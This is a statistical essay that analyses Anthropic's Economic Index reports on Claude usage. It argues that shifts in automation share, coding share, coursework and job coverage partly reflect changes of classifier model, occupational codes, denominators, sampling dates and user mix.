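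The published figures support them on task mix. In March 2025, Anthropic found that augmentation was nearly 75% in Community and Social Service tasks and close to 50% in coding and production tasks. Automation therefore ranged from about 25% to about 50% between categories. From March to August, the major categories that shrank in Appel and colleagues' chart lost about 7% of all conversations between them. Even if every one of those had moved from the least automated category to the most automated, total automation would have risen by less than 2 points (7 × 0.25 = 1.75). The category that shrank most was coding, which is among the most automated, so the real effect of the shift was probably to lower automation a little. (This leaves open changes within a category, such as programmers asking for whole programs instead of repairs.)

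The breadth of the shift is weaker evidence that users caused it, because Sonnet 4 classified both programmers' and teachers' conversations. If it was more likely than the previous model to label a short exchange directive, directive use would have risen across many occupations at once, as Appel and colleagues found. Only the rerun can separate a change in the classifier from a change in the users, and it attributes about 3 points to the users.

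### Was automation ahead in August?

When Sonnet 4 classified the conversations, automation led augmentation by 49% to about 47%. The 47% follows from Anthropic's later statement that augmentation rose 5 points to 52% in November, and also from subtracting automation and the unclassified 3.9% from 100%. The lead is fragile because moving 1% of conversations from automation to augmentation would have produced a tie, and the human reviewers in the first paper disagreed with more than 9% of the labels.

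Sorting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved about four in every hundred conversations. Appel and colleagues didn't publish the augmentation share from that run, but if the older model left about 4% unclassified, as Sonnet 4 did, augmentation was about 51%. That would put it 6 points ahead of automation's 45% in August, so automation would not have overtaken it. This inference is fairly safe, because for automation to lead with only 45%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have had to leave more than 10% of the conversations unclassified, over twice the highest rate Anthropic has reported for Claude.ai.

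Sonnet 4 may be more accurate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since better accuracy was Anthropic's reason for its first change of model. Careful human readers might also have put automation at 49% in August. But in that case the March figure should come from Sonnet 4 too. If Sonnet 4 would have added the same 4 points in March, automation would have been at 46% then, against roughly 51% for augmentation, and would still have overtaken it by August.

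Automation may have overtaken augmentation if Sonnet 4 is used throughout, but it almost certainly didn't if Claude 3.7 Sonnet is used throughout. Under that assumption, automation's share rises 3 points with either model, but the choice of model can affect whether it passes 50%. In their introduction, Appel and colleagues describe Claude.ai as about 50% automated, which is a better summary of the August data than the claim that automation had moved ahead.

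### The November reversal

Three months later, augmentation was ahead again. Automation fell 4 points to 45%, augmentation rose 5 points to 52%, and directive use fell 7 points to 32%. Anthropic described this as a broad-based shift back toward augmented use. Its wording for the rise in augmentation varied, from "edged" up in the web summary to "grew" in the PDF and "jumped" in the first chapter.

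Anthropic had changed the classifying model again, to Sonnet 4.5, and called the effects of such changes "modest" without citing a new rerun. The only effect it has published is the 4-point difference in August, which is as large as the November fall in automation. An error of that size is modest compared with the 30-point gap between Claude.ai and the API, but it could account for the whole reversal.

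How much it does account for depends on how Sonnet 4.5 sorts:

- If it sorts as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, November's 45% belongs next to the 45% from the August rerun, and automation didn't fall at all.
- If it sorts as Sonnet 4 did, the whole 4-point fall is real.
- If it finds automation even more readily than Sonnet 4, people moved away from automation by more than 4 points.

The third possibility is easy to overlook. A newer model isn't necessarily more accurate than the one before it, and an unmeasured classifier effect can hide a real change as well as create the appearance of one.

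Anthropic suggests that new features had made people more collaborative. Between August and November, it says, Claude gained the ability to create files, a memory that persists between conversations, and Skills, which let people customise how Claude carries out a workflow. These could encourage collaboration, since someone who receives a spreadsheet may ask for several corrections, where before they would have copied out a table and left. But they could also encourage delegation, since Claude needs less supervision if it can make the file and remember the house style. The features arrived in the same interval as the new classifying model, so the overall percentages can't separate their effects. The report doesn't compare people who used the features with people who didn't, with all their conversations classified by Sonnet 4.5, which would be more informative.

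Anthropic also argues that the shift back appeared across occupations, not only in the tasks that had grown, such as design and education. As in August, this makes a change in task mix an unlikely explanation but does little to rule out the classifier as the cause.

The details are weak evidence both for a change in how the models labelled conversations and for a change in behaviour. Anthropic says that task iteration drove most of the increase in augmentation, with learning contributing less. The boundary between directive and task iteration is one of the hardest to draw, because it depends on how much revision counts as collaboration, so two models are likely to disagree about it. Feedback loops also recovered from about 10% to about 13%, even though coding, where most of them occur, had become a smaller part of Claude.ai use. That is a little odd if only behaviour changed, and makes more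 sense if Sonnet 4 labelled some feedback loops as directive and Sonnet 4.5 did not. However, these are differences between rounded figures, and people may have brought Claude longer debugging sessions.

Over the same period, automation in the API barely changed, from 77% to about 75%. If Sonnet 4.5 were generally less likely to label records as automation, the API figure would probably have fallen further. But each API record is a single request and response, so it contains few repeated revisions that the two models could classify differently. The models could label API records the same way and still label long Claude.ai conversations differently.

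### Is there an underlying trend toward automation?

Anthropic noted that automation was still higher in November than in January 2025, at 45% against 41%. It concluded that the underlying trend was still toward automation and that the August spike had overstated its speed. This comparison only weakly supports that conclusion, though it may be right. The difference is again 4 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the first sample while Sonnet 4.5 sorted the last, with two other models in between. Anthropic also dropped its work screen during that time.

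The August rerun is better evidence because the same model classified both samples, with a result of 42% for March and 45% for August. But those are only two samples, five months apart, and there is nothing comparable after August. The February 2026 figure doesn't help much, because it is only one point lower than November's and the classifying model may have changed again. Anthropic associates that release with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on the front page of its dataset, but those could be the models that classified the conversations or the ones people were talking to.

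There is also less reason than before to expect automation to rise steadily. In September 2025, Appel and colleagues suggested that people might delegate more as they gained confidence in Claude. If so, experienced users should delegate the most. But in March 2026, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier iterated more with Claude than newer users did, and were much less likely to hand over a whole task. Anthropic acknowledged that this "pushes back" against its earlier hypothesis.

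This comparison avoids the main weakness of the time series. Both groups come from the same week of conversations, so a change of model between reports can't have created the difference. Appel and colleagues had found a similar pattern between countries in August. After adjusting for the kinds of task, they found that people delegated more in countries with low use of Claude per person and collaborated more where use was high.

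However, neither comparison follows the same people over time. Early adopters may always have been more inclined to work through a problem, and people who tried Claude and gave up aren't in the sample. So the results don't prove that experience makes people delegate less, though they make it harder to treat a rising automation share as the natural result of growing familiarity.

Automation could also be rising across Claude as a whole without rising on Claude.ai. According to Anthropic, coding has been moving from Claude.ai, where people do it more collaboratively, to more automated workflows in the API. That shift can raise the overall share of automation even if the share falls in each product. For example, if automation fell from 45% to 44% on Claude.ai and from 75% to 70% in the API, while the API grew from 40% to 60% of all use, the combined share would rise from 57% to almost 60%. The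 published percentages can't be combined this way to show whether Claude use overall is becoming more automated, because Anthropic samples a million records from each product regardless of its real size, and a conversation isn't the same unit as an API record.

### The sharp fall in the API data

The largest recent change may be in the API. In the March 2026 report, Anthropic says that automation in first-party API traffic "decreased sharply" and refers readers to a chart in the appendix. The main text doesn't quantify or explain the fall. The fall is surprising because the same report describes coding as migrating to the API because workflows there are more automated, and says that tasks that move there may become more exposed to automation.

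A large fall in API automation is also hard to reconcile with the report's introduction, where Anthropic says that augmentation increased only slightly in both Claude.ai and API traffic. Every record counts as automation, augmentation or neither, so if automation fell a lot and augmentation rose a little, the share counted as neither must have grown a lot. Either one of the two descriptions is imprecise, or Claude classified many more API records as fitting none of the five modes.

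It would make sense for more records to be unclassifiable, because so many of Claude Code's small calls were entering the sample. One of those calls might contain only the contents of a file and an instruction to continue. The original prompt tells Claude to judge how "the human" structures requests and to answer "None" when there isn't enough context. If Anthropic still uses similar wording, "None" would be a reasonable answer for such a record, because it contains almost nothing the human wrote. But the programmer may have handed over the whole job an hour earlier, in which case the work was highly automated even though the record isn't counted that way.

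The choice of total then matters much more than it does on Claude.ai. The released data define automation as a share of classified records. If, for example, API automation fell 10 points as a share of all records, from 75% to 65%, while augmentation rose from 22% to 24% and unclassified records rose from 3% to 11%, automation as a share of classified records would fall only 4 points, from 77% to 73%.

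The growth of Claude Code could also explain the fall. Programmers often watch it work and correct it, so it may have brought more collaborative work into traffic that used to consist mainly of unattended business processes. That would be a real change in the API sample, but it wouldn't mean that any firm had put people back into an automated process. A new classifying model could also have contributed. PPC Land attributes the fall to a shift in how workflows are classified, but Anthropic doesn't give that explanation in its main text. Two figures would narrow the possibilities considerably: the share of API records that Claude couldn't classify, and the automation share with Claude Code removed from both samples.

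## Is coding a growing or a shrinking share of Claude use?

Coding fell from about 37% of Claude.ai conversations in August 2025 to roughly 30% in February 2026, if both samples use the same occupational codes. Its share of API records rose from 44% to about 50%, though some or all of that rise could come from how Claude Code's work is counted. Anthropic hasn't published the relative size of the two products, so readers can't calculate coding's share of all Claude use from its figures.

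The table gives the Computer and Mathematical share, which Anthropic describes as "(mostly) coding-related". A tilde marks an estimate explained below, and a dash means Anthropic's main text has no figure.

| Sample | Claude.ai | First-party API |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 37.2% | – |
| March 2025 | 39.6% | – |
| August 2025 | 36.9% | 44% |
| November 2025 | 34% | 46% |
| February 2026, as published | 35% | – |
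| February 2026, on the older occupational codes | ~30% | ~50% |

Between January and August 2025, coding's share of Claude.ai use rose a little and then fell back to where it began. Anthropic's January 2026 report measured the decline from the March peak and found a fall of 6 points by November, but the fall from the first sample was only 3 points. A different Claude model sorted each of these samples, and Anthropic hasn't reported how the coding share changes when two models sort the same sample, so movements of 2 or 3 points could be classifier effects. The fall of 6 or 7 points between August 2025 and February 2026 is harder to explain this way, because it is larger than the one classifier effect Anthropic has measured. That effect was for automation, though, and the effect for coding could be a different size.

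### Why 35% in February isn't a rise

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that coding made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations, one percentage point more than in November. Later in the same chapter, it said that coding's share of Claude.ai had decreased by 18% since August. These claims are inconsistent as stated, because a drop from 36.9% in August to 35% is a decrease of only 5%. Reading the 18% as percentage points doesn't resolve the inconsistency, since that would leave coding at 19%.

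The explanation is probably a change in occupational codes, which Anthropic discloses in a footnote. It calculated the 35% with the 2019 edition of the O\*NET codes, whereas earlier reports used the 2010 edition. If the newer edition lists a task under a computing occupation and the older one listed it elsewhere, every conversation matched to that task now counts as coding.

Anthropic doesn't give the size of this effect, or say which edition it used for the 18%. There are two possibilities:

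- If it used the 2010 codes for both samples, coding fell from 36.9% to about 30% (36.9 × 0.82), and the newer codes turn that 30% into 35%.
- If it used the 2019 codes for both, coding fell to 35% from about 43% (35 ÷ 0.82), and the newer codes turn August's 36.9% into 43%.

In both cases the newer codes add about 5 or 6 points, and coding lost nearly a fifth of its share. November's 34% would be about 39% on the newer codes, so from November to February coding fell from 34% to 30% on the older codes, or from 39% to 35% on the newer ones. The published figures can be reconciled on that assumption. Someone could check it by applying both editions of the codes to the task data Anthropic releases.

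Two other results in the March report make more sense if coding's share fell. The ten most common tasks dropped from 24% of Claude.ai conversations to 19%, which Anthropic attributes partly to coding moving to the API. The average US wage for the tasks people brought to Claude.ai also fell, from $49.30 an hour to $47.90, and Anthropic lists a decrease in coding among the causes. Both results depend on the same task labels, so they aren't separate evidence about what people did. But they suggest that Anthropic's analysis found a fall, and that the 35% figure is the exception.

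Anthropic's main text doesn't give coding's share of API use in February, only a 14% increase since August. Applying that increase to August's 44% gives about 50% under the older codes. The share might be higher under the newer codes.

### Two coding shares for the same week in November

The January 2026 report contains another mismatch. In the first chapter, Anthropic puts coding at 34% of Claude.ai conversations and 46% of API records. In the second, it gives 36% and 52% for the same sample, without explaining the difference.

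The two chapters' figures most likely differ because they use different denominators. In the documentation for the released data, Anthropic defines an occupational group's share as a percentage of *classified* O\*NET tasks. It has separate labels for conversations that match no task and for those that it filtered out for privacy or couldn't classify. If the first chapter gives shares of all conversations and the second gives shares of classified tasks only, the two figures for every group within a product should differ by the same proportion. The report gives both figures for two other groups.

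| Product and occupational group | First chapter | Second chapter | First ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, Computer and Mathematical | 34% | 36% | 0.94 |
| Claude.ai, Educational Instruction and Library | 15% | 16% | 0.94 |
| API, Computer and Mathematical | 46% | 52% | 0.88 |
| API, Office and Administrative Support | 13% | 15% | 0.87 |

The proportions match within each product, allowing for rounding to whole percentages. They imply that about 6% of Claude.ai conversations and 12% of API records had no usable task label. The API figure is higher, as expected when each record is a single exchange. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this explanation, but it accounts for all four pairs.

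The September 2025 report has a similar but smaller discrepancy. Appel and colleagues put coding at 36% in the text and 36.9% in the chart, educational tasks at 12.4% and 12.7%, and scientific tasks at 7.2% and 7.4%. Again, the text figures are all lower by nearly the same proportion, between 2% and 3%, which suggests that the text and chart use different denominators.

This affects how far coding's share of Claude.ai use fell between August and November. From the September chart's 36.9% to the January report's 34%, the fall is about 3 points. If the chart used classified tasks, the like-for-like comparison is either 36.9% with 36%, a fall of about 1 point, or 36% with 34%, a fall of 2 points.

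Mixing figures from the two chapters distorts the API trend more. Combining August's 44% from the first chapter with November's 52% from the second makes coding's share appear to rise 8 points in three months, then fall to about 50% by February. The first chapter's figures alone show a steadier rise, from 44% to 46% to about 50%.

### Has coding moved to the API?

Anthropic attributes the two trends to coding moving from Claude.ai to the API, and it expects this move to be a sign that the jobs involved are closer to changing.

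A migration would produce the pattern in the table, with coding down in one product and up in the other. But Claude.ai was also gaining users who ask about sport, shopping and home repairs, which could produce the same pattern even if no programmers moved. Coding's share fell by 18%, so if total traffic grew by 22% between August and February, the number of coding conversations on Claude.ai stayed the same (1 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22). If traffic grew by more, the number rose. Anthropic doesn't publish total traffic, but it describes its user base as growing rapidly, so a rise is quite possible.

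Tracking individual accounts would give better evidence of migration, by showing whether people who coded on Claude.ai in August did less of it there after they took up Claude Code. The main text of Anthropic's March report includes no such comparison. Anthropic's explanation is still plausible, since Claude Code is built for work that programmers used to do by pasting code into a chat window.

The two series also don't show whether coding is growing across Claude as a whole. Coding's share fell by between 6 and 7 percentage points on Claude.ai and rose by about 6 in the API. With a constant balance between the products, coding's combined share would have risen only if the API made up more than about half of all use. This comparison is rough because the two series use different units.

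### One coding job, many API records

Coding's share of API records can also rise even if nobody brings Claude any more coding, because one Claude Code job becomes many records.

Coding's share of API records can rise even when the mix of jobs stays the same, if a few programmers switch to Claude Code. Suppose that Claude receives 1,000 jobs through the API in one week, each as a single request, and that 400 of them are coding. The next week brings the same 1,000 jobs, but five programmers do theirs in Claude Code. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, discussed below, a typical session has about four turns, and each prompt sets off around ten actions by Claude, such as reading a file or running a command. If each action counts as one API record, each of the five jobs becomes 40 records.

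| | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|
| Coding jobs | 400 | 400 |
| Other jobs | 600 | 600 |
| Coding jobs done in Claude Code | 0 | 5 |
| Coding records | 400 | 595 |
| All records | 1,000 | 1,195 |
| Coding as a share of jobs | 40% | 40% |
| Coding as a share of records | 40% | 50% |

Coding's share of records rose by 10 points, although only half a percent of the jobs changed form. The real effect depends on how many actions Claude takes in one call and whether the classifier recognises each fragment as coding. A call that only reads a configuration file might get another label or none.

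The splitting also means that a move from Claude.ai to the API would change the two counts by different amounts. If those five programmers had previously used Claude.ai, the Claude.ai count would lose five conversations and the API count would gain 200 records. A small number of people leaving Claude.ai could therefore produce a large rise in recorded API coding.

Given all this, the API figure rose surprisingly little, from 44% in August to 50% in February. Those two figures are Anthropic's, and the others here are assumed for illustration. Suppose that Claude Code made up 10% of API records in August and 40% in February, that 80% of its records counted as coding, and that coding made up 40% of all other records. The total would then be 44% in August and 56% in February. For February's total to be 50%, coding would have to fall from 40% to 30% of the other records. So the API share could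 rise even if coding became a smaller share of what businesses use the API for in their own applications. Many of Claude Code's calls may also have been classified under other occupations. Publishing the coding share without Claude Code's records would show which explanation is right.

### Claude Code counted by the session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) also studies Claude Code, but it avoids the splitting by counting each session once, however many calls it contains. It covers about 400,000 sessions from around 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier reads each transcript and chooses one of nine "work modes" according to the session's main purpose.

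Over the whole period, 25% of sessions were for writing code, 26% for fixing it, and 5% for testing it or coordinating other agents. Another 17% were for operating software, such as deploying or monitoring it, and 14% were for exploring an existing system or planning a change. The remaining 13% produced data analysis or prose. So even in a product built for programmers, the share of coding depends on how broadly coding is defined. It is 56% for direct work on code, 73% if operating software is included, and 87% if exploring and planning are included as well.

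Over the seven months, data analysis and writing grew from about 10% to 20% of Claude Code sessions, so software work fell from about 90% to 80%. This is compatible with the rise in coding's share of API traffic, because more people may have been using Claude Code, and a growing product that is 80% software work can still raise that share. But Claude Code's growth is becoming a poorer measure of growth in coding.

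Counting by record and counting by session also weight people differently. Anthropic found that a prompt leads to about 5 actions in a typical novice's session and 12 in an expert's, so experts' work contributes more records per prompt. It also found that Claude averages more than 100 actions per prompt in about 2% of sessions. A few very long jobs can therefore make up a large share of the API data but only a tiny share of sessions.

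The study leaves out Claude Code running inside automated pipelines and other companies' programming tools, which Anthropic acknowledges is a substantial share of activity. It also uses "Computer and Mathematical" to describe the person's job, while the Economic Index uses it to describe the task. A lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in contracts counts under law in the study, but would most likely count under coding in the Index.

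### Did people move from fixing code to writing it?

In September 2025, Appel and colleagues reported that the share of Claude.ai conversations involving creating code had more than doubled, from 4.1% to 8.6%, while the share involving debugging and error correction had fallen from 16.1% to 13.3%. They suggested that models had become reliable enough for people to spend less time fixing problems and more time making things. A footnote lists every task label behind the two totals, and the individual labels show a much less consistent pattern.

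| Task label | Earlier | August 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Creating code** | **4.1%** | **8.6%** | **+4.5** |
| Write new programs or modify existing programs | 1.5% | 4.9% | +3.4 |
| Five other labels together | 2.6% | 3.7% | +1.1 |
| **Debugging and error correction** | **16.1%** | **13.3%** | **−2.8** |
| Modify existing software to correct errors, one variant | 2.5% | 3.8% | +1.3 |
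| Modify existing software to correct errors, another variant | 4.8% | 2.7% | −2.1 |
| Diagnose, troubleshoot and resolve hardware or software problems | 1.6% | 2.5% | +0.9 |
| Four other labels together | 7.2% | 4.3% | −2.9 |

Three-quarters of the rise in creation comes from one label, "write new programs or modify existing programs", which also covers changes to existing code. A request to repair a function that returns the wrong total fits that label about as well as it fits the error-correction labels. If the August classifier assigned the broader label in 2.8% of conversations where the earlier one would have assigned an error-correction label, the whole fall in debugging would be an effect of the classifier, and the rise in creation would shrink from 4.5 points to 1.7.

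The two variants of "modify existing software to correct errors" show that something like this probably happened. They begin with nearly the same words, yet one rose by 1.3 points and the other fell by 2.1. A new model choosing differently between similar labels would explain this far more easily than a change in programmers' habits. Adding the variants together removes the problem for that pair, leaving a modest fall from 7.3% to 6.5%, but it can't correct for shifts between coding and non-coding labels.

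The selection of labels adds to the doubt. Appel and colleagues built the two groups from task labels whose share had changed by at least 0.2 points, so the 16.1% covers only the debugging labels that moved that much, not all debugging on Claude.ai. If ten small creation labels had each fallen by 0.15 points, for instance, none would have been included, though together they would have offset a third of the reported rise. Choosing labels because they changed also tends to pick out those on which two classifiers disagree.

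The classifiers did differ. The September report's introduction presents the shift as a change over eight months, while the chapter discusses it alongside features launched between March and August, so it is unclear which earlier sample is the baseline. Whichever it is, an older Claude model sorted it. The August rerun with Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have settled the matter, but Appel and colleagues don't report what it showed for these labels. Handa and colleagues also found that two ways of sorting agreed least on single tasks, so claims like this one most need a rerun.

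Later figures don't continue the trend. In November 2025, Anthropic found that the most common task on Claude.ai was modifying software to correct errors, at 6% of conversations. In August, that label had two variants, neither above 3.8%, and both ranked below "write new programs or modify existing programs". Debugging may have rebounded within three months, or Sonnet 4.5 may have assigned the labels differently from Sonnet 4. Anthropic may also have merged the two variants, which together made up 6.5% in August, in which case debugging's share barely changed.

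The session-based study gives half of the claim some support. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of Claude Code sessions in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. This result is sturdier than the one from September. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for its classifiers unless otherwise noted, so the fall doesn't straddle a known change of model, and "fixing" is one broad category instead of seven overlapping ones. Anthropic also compared the labels with automatic records of each session. In more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code, the records showed changes to code. (That confirms that people were working on code, though not whether they were repairing it or adding to it.)

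The Claude Code figures don't support the other half. Fixing fell by 14 points, while operating software gained 7 and data analysis and writing gained about 10. Those gains exceed the fall, so the remaining modes, including writing new code, must have lost about 3 points combined. People using Claude Code moved from repair work to running software and to work that isn't code. These figures cover a different product and a later period, so they don't refute what Appel and colleagues said about Claude.ai. Debugging may well have declined there too, but Appel and colleagues' figures can't separate that decline from a change in labeling.

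### A sixth or a third?

In June 2026, Anthropic used a new output classifier and found that code and technical work, such as apps and scripts, made up about a sixth of chat and Cowork conversations. Four months earlier, it had assigned 35% of Claude.ai conversations to computing tasks. Most of the gap probably comes from the difference in categories rather than a decline in coding.

A person who asks why a database query is slow may get an explanation and no code. That conversation counts as coding when it is matched to an occupational task, but as an explanation when it is sorted by output. Similarly, a specification for a new program would count as a document when sorted by output. The sample also changed to include Cowork, but another figure in the June report suggests that this wasn't the main reason for the lower coding share. About 30% of the people who answered Anthropic's survey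 had computing jobs, which Anthropic calls comparable to the group's share of Claude usage. So the occupational measure was still somewhere near 30% when the output measure was a sixth. If both describe roughly the same traffic, at most a little over half of the conversations about computing tasks ended in code.

"Comparable" is too vague to extend the series in the table, and Anthropic doesn't say which products that usage share covers. The share therefore isn't good evidence of a further fall from 35%.

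Both measures count each conversation once, regardless of its length. Among work-related conversations, Anthropic found that building an app takes more than three times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as the median conversation, while a typical explanation takes about a fifth as many. Building an app therefore takes at least fifteen times as much text as a typical explanation. Coding probably makes up well over a sixth of chat and Cowork use when measured by the amount of text Claude processes.

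## How much of the change comes from who was sampled, when, and how many?

Sampling explains part of several changes that Anthropic has reported, though not always as Anthropic suggests. School holidays probably caused about 2 points of the 7-point fall in coursework between November 2025 and February 2026. New users explain at most 2 points of the 7-point rise in personal use over the same months. The share of jobs in which Claude has done at least a quarter of the tasks rose from 36% to 49%. Anthropic pooled several samples to get the 49% figure, so the share would probably have risen somewhat even if nobody had changed how they used Claude.

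### One week from each season

Anthropic drew its last three one-off samples in early August 2025, mid-November 2025 and early February 2026. The August sample runs from Monday to Monday and the other two from Thursday to Thursday, so each contains one weekend.

That balance matters because people use Claude differently at weekends. With the continuous sampling it introduced for its June 2026 report, Anthropic found that personal use made up around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. That gap is about twice the rise in personal use between November and February. The 11-day sample from March 2025 is less comparable with the others, because 11 days can include two, three or four weekend days. At the June report's rates, and with equal traffic every day, having four weekend days instead of two would raise the personal share by 2 or 3 points.

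Sampling whole weeks doesn't correct for the time of year. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, tax-related requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed about as high on 15 April and dropped sharply the next day. Comparing a one-week sample from mid-April with one from May would therefore show a large drop in tax-related requests simply because the tax season had ended.

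The academic year affects the series more, because students are a large group of users. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that educational tasks had "risen steadily" from 9% of Claude.ai conversations in the first sample to 15% in November. But the first sample comes from the week before Christmas, when many universities have stopped teaching, and November is in the middle of term. August is also a holiday month in much of the world, and educational tasks were already above 12% in that month's sample. So about half of the 6-point rise appeared between two samples from quiet periods for students and is unlikely to be seasonal, while the rest coincided with the return to class.

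### Coursework after the holidays

By February 2026, coursework had fallen from 19% to 12% of conversations. Anthropic found that it fell by 12 percentage points in countries where most students were on break and by 5 points in countries where school was in session.

If the share in countries on break would otherwise have fallen 5 points, as it did elsewhere, the holidays account for the other 2 points of the overall 7-point fall. Rounding could change that estimate by about a point either way. The comparison between countries is good evidence that the calendar had an effect. The same classifier presumably sorted conversations from both groups, so a new one that labelled fewer conversations as coursework would have lowered the share in both.

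The 5-point fall in term-time countries is harder to explain. The calendar may have contributed there too, since mid-November is closer to essay deadlines and exams than early February, when many students are starting a new term. Newer users may also have diluted the share, or a change of classifier could have lowered it.

### Did casual users cause the rise in personal use?

Personal use rose from 35% to 42% between the same two samples, and work fell from 46% to 45%. Because the three shares add up to 100%, a fall in coursework raises the personal share even if people ask no more personal questions. The table starts from 1,000 conversations in November and changes one thing at a time.

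| | Work | Personal | Coursework |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 46% | 35% | 19% |
| If 80 coursework conversations disappeared | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| If people added 120 personal conversations | 41% | 42% | 17% |
| February 2026 | 45% | 42% | 12% |

The February figures fit a mixture in which, for every 1,000 conversations in November, about 65 coursework conversations disappeared and people added about 80 personal ones. Neither change alone explains the figures, because losing coursework would have raised the personal share by only 3 points, and adding personal conversations would have cut the work share by 5 points.

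Anthropic attributes the growth in personal use partly to the casual users who began signing up around February. Its Super Bowl advertisements ran during the sampling window and attracted many people who had never used Claude. These newcomers seem to use it more casually. The requests with the lowest average user tenure (time since signup) included writing haikus, checking sports scores and suggesting food for a party, while those with the highest included AI research, revising manuscripts and raising money for a startup.

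But newcomers can explain only a small part of the increase. Anthropic divided the February users into those who had signed up at least six months earlier and everyone else. According to the tables that Business Data Solutions transcribed, personal use made up 44.3% of the newer users' conversations and 40.3% of the long-standing users'. Without the newer users, the February personal share would still have been about 40%, well above November's 35%. So newer users added about 2 points to the February figure, but they explain less than 2 points of the increase because the November sample included newer users too.

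Most of the rise must therefore have another cause. All the long-standing users had signed up before the November sample, so they weren't part of the February influx. Some may have returned to dormant accounts after seeing the advertisements, or people who used Claude for coursework in November may have used it for other things in February. A change of classifier could also have raised the personal share among both old and new users. Reclassifying the November conversations with the February classifier would show how much of the rise came from that change.

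### How new users can raise the automation share

The difference between newer and long-standing users is larger for collaboration modes than for personal use.

| Mode | Signed up less than six months ago | Signed up at least six months ago |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 38.1% | 29.4% |
| Feedback loop | 11.7% | 12.1% |
| **Automation** | **49.8%** | **41.5%** |
| Task iteration | 24.5% | 28.2% |
| Validation | 4.4% | 5.6% |
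| Learning | 21.3% | 24.7% |
| **Augmentation** | **50.2%** | **58.5%** |

Each group's five modes add up to 100%, so these shares probably leave out conversations that fit none of them. Let *n* be the share of conversations that come from newer users. The automation share for everyone is then

automation = 49.8*n* + 41.5(1 − *n*) = 41.5 + 8.3*n*

Every 10-point increase in the newer users' share adds about 0.8 points to automation, even if nobody in either group changes their habits.

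| Share of conversations from newer users | Directive | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32.0% | 44.0% |
| 50% | 33.8% | 45.7% |
| 70% | 35.5% | 47.3% |

Anthropic's main text doesn't give the newer users' share in February, but the published averages suggest it was about half. An even split gives 45% for work, 42% for personal use, 12% for coursework and 44% for automation once unclassified conversations are included, all of which match the published figures.

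Changes in the user mix can therefore move the automation series by a point or two, but they can't easily explain the larger changes. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet sorted both samples, automation rose by about 3 points from March to August 2025. Newer users' share of conversations would have had to rise by 36 points in those five months to cause that alone (3 ÷ 0.083). Anthropic said its consumer base was broadening at the time, so newer users probably account for a smaller part of the rise. The 4-point fall from August to November is even harder to explain this way, because their share would have had to drop by nearly 50 points.

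From November to February, the mix of users should have pushed automation up, but it fell by a point. Suppose that newer users' share rose from 40% to 50%. Automation would have risen by 0.8 points if neither group had changed, so the published fall of 1 point would correspond to a fall of about 1.8 points within the groups. Either people delegated less in February or the classifier labelled fewer of their conversations as automation. (The 40% is invented, and all these estimates assume that the gap between the groups was the same in earlier samples.)

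Much of the gap could come from newer users bringing more simple requests, rather than from their inexperience. Someone who asks for a haiku usually wants only a haiku, so the request is directive whether or not the person is new to Claude.

Anthropic samples conversations instead of people, which gives heavy users more weight. It says it found no substantive difference in past work when it stratified the sample by user. That is reassuring about a single report, but the mix of users can still change from one report to the next. Anthropic could correct for this by keeping the weights of newer and long-standing users fixed across reports, as statisticians do with age groups when they compare death rates between populations of different ages.

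### Why job coverage rose from 36% to 49%

Handa and colleagues found that 36% of occupations had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks. In January 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 49%, "combining across reports". The earlier figure comes from one sample of about a million conversations, and the later one from as many as four samples.

A pooled count includes every task that has appeared in any sample, even if nobody brings it to Claude again. The 49% therefore reflects all the tasks Claude has been seen doing since the first sample, and it can't fall as new samples are added.

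Pooling also gives rare tasks more chances to reach the minimum count. Anthropic's coverage analysis includes tasks that appear in at least 15 conversations. Suppose a task's share of Claude use stays constant all year, at an average of 12 in every million conversations. Some samples of a million will still include it 15 or more times by chance. The table gives the probability of this, assuming random sampling and ignoring the separate minimum for accounts.

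| Average conversations per million | Chance of reaching 15 in one sample | Chance of reaching 15 in at least one of four |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 29% |
| 12 | 23% | 64% |
| 15 | 53% | 95% |
| 20 | 90% | Over 99% |

So about four in ten of the tasks that average 12 conversations would be missing from the first sample but present in the pooled data, even though their popularity never changed. If Anthropic adds up the conversations across samples before applying the minimum, the effect is larger, because a task would need fewer than four conversations per million to be included.

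The cutoff for occupations magnifies these small changes. If Claude has been seen doing four of an occupation's 20 tasks, the occupation is at 20% and doesn't count. Seeing Claude do one more rare task raises it to 25%, and the occupation is then counted.

Classification errors also accumulate. Human reviewers rejected 14% of the task assignments they checked for the first paper. At that rate, a sample of a million would contain about 140,000 wrongly assigned conversations. That would average about seven for each of the 19,530 tasks, almost half the minimum of 15. Because errors aren't spread evenly, some tasks probably reach the minimum through errors alone. The classifying model also changed between the samples. If one model tends to assign a particular label and the next tends to assign a near-duplicate, both labels end up in the pooled total, even though people were asking for the same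 thing.

Claude gained users and features during 2025, and people may well have brought it work from more occupations, but the published percentages can't separate that from the effect of pooling samples. A fair comparison would calculate coverage separately for each sample, using the same number of conversations, the same minimum and the same classifier. If 49% of jobs passed the mark in the November sample alone, that would be strong evidence of wider use.

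The February 2026 sample gives a partial test. After adding it, Anthropic found that the cumulative figure "barely changed" and that far fewer new tasks appeared than in the previous report. This could mean that use had stopped spreading to new kinds of work, or that the pooled list already contained most of the tasks likely to reach 15. It would also fit a classifier effect in November, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4, because a new model can introduce many new labels the first time it sorts a sample but adds fewer the second time. That explanation holds only if the same or a similar model sorted the February sample, which Anthropic's main text doesn't establish.

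Anthropic has proposed a measure called effective AI coverage, which is better for judging how much a job might change because it weights each task by how much of a worker's time it takes and how often Claude succeeds at it. Data entry workers score highly even though Claude covers only two of their nine tasks, because one of those two makes up most of the job. However, a task still counts only if it appears in the data, so a larger sample can raise this measure too.

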